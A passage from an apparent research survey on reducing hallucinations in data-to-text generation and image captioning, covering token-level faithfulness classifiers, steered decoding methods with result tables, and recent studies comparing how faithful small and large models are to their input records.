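They trained their classifier on labels that change at the first unsupported token. In "Maria Novak was born in Brno in 1926", every token before "1926" is labelled supported, and "1926" and everything after it is labelled unsupported. Labelling the whole sentence as false would train the classifier to mark "Maria Novak was born in Brno" as false, although it is true. Snel and Oh (2025) provide some support for this choice in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, where they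 found that the first token of a hallucination is much easier to detect than the later ones.

An automatic evaluator scored how well the replies agreed with the passage (groundedness) and how natural they sounded.

| Method | Groundedness | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, unsteered | 75.7 | 71.7 |
| NADO | 81.1 | 74.1 |
| FUDGE | 83.5 | 73.7 |
| First-error labels, token by token | 87.9 | 70.3 |
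| First-error labels with tree search | 91.8 | 62.3 |
| Flan-T5, fine-tuned on the task | 95.2 | 76.4 |

Tree search explores several continuations before choosing a token. It gave the best groundedness of any steering method but lowered the evaluator's naturalness score by more than nine points. Human raters, however, found the tree-search replies more fluent than the unsteered ones, rating them 2.92 and 2.64 out of 3. Two of the three raters co-wrote the paper.

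Steering can therefore make a frozen general model more faithful to its source, but fine-tuning the same model worked better on both measures. The human raters also found unsteered ChatGPT more faithful than the steered Flan-T5 (2.62 against 2.37). In a second test, on news summaries, the steered model was as faithful as ChatGPT but left out more, scoring 2.40 for completeness against ChatGPT's 2.88.

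### Faithfulness classifiers since 2024

More recent systems mostly apply faithfulness classifiers to documents and images. *Lookback Lens* (2024) uses a classifier to choose among candidate passages of a summary. The classifier takes as input the generator's attention maps, which record how much the model draws on each earlier token. *COMPASS* (2025) also uses a detector that takes attention as input, but uses the detector to change the model's attention as the model generates text.

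Describing an image is like describing a data record because the text should mention what is there and nothing else. In *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding*, Mañas, D'Oro and colleagues (2025) trained one scorer to detect invented objects and built another to estimate how many real objects the text had covered. A frozen LLaVA-1.5 model generated 30 versions of the next sentence, and the decoder kept the one with the highest weighted combination of the two scores. They compared whole sentences because text cut off mid-word can receive a misleadingly low score.

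| Weight on avoiding invented objects | Invented objects | Real objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 15.1% | 81.3% |
| 1 | 4.5% | 76.0% |
| 0.25 | 7.7% | 81.6% |
| 0 | 24.2% | 85.2% |

Using only the scorer for invented objects made the descriptions less complete. Giving it a quarter of the weight halved the share of invented objects without losing real ones. So, at least in this task, a faithfulness classifier works better alongside a separate measure of coverage.

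Other systems don't use a separate classifier. *Token-Guard* (Zhu, Rong and Luo, 2026) scores candidate tokens using the generator's own hidden states and probabilities, then rewrites weak passages. On question-answering and reading tasks, this raised the average F1 score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model from 28.3 to 51.0. *Grounded Decoding* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) combines two sets of next-token probabilities from the same model, one based on the question and the retrieved documents, the other on the documents alone. It reports more accurate answers and better citations than ordinary decoding.

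### How much is left for a critic to correct

Current models make fewer of the mistakes that Lango and Dušek set out to remove. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, asked nine open models to describe true, altered and invented records in four languages. A language model rated the texts for faithfulness from 1 to 5. Without steering, the two largest generators averaged 4.90 and 4.96 and the smallest 3.49, so a critic has more to correct in small models' output.

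A model can still write the wrong date when a record contradicts what it has memorized. One altered record dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, but Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the true year. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026) distinguishes such faithfulness errors, which contradict the input, from factuality errors, which contradict real-world facts. A critic would have to check the year against the record rather than against facts it has memorized. These cases were uncommon, since altering the records lowered the average rating by only 0.05 points.

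*An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* (Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues, 2026) compared prompted models with a fine-tuned T5 model, which is closer to the generator in the critic experiment. Human annotators checked 110 WebNLG descriptions from T5 and 110 from Nemotron 3 Ultra, a 550-billion-parameter model. T5 omitted facts in 11 texts and Nemotron in one. The two models were closer in the number of texts with some unfaithful content, with 14 for T5 and nine for Nemotron.

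But the two models made different kinds of errors. T5 often altered names and values or reversed relations, and one of two language-model judges flagged every such error. Nemotron's errors were all plausible additions that the record did not support. Across both systems, the judges flagged only one of 12 such additions, even though they had access to the record and the finished text. A critic that sees only a prefix would have less information.

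An alternative is to generate the text with explicit rules. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Building Interpretable Rule-Based Data-to-Text Systems* (2025) describes a system whose rules are Python code that a programmer can inspect and repair. The system omitted facts about as often as a prompted language model and significantly less often than a fine-tuned BART model, but it produced some hallucinations.
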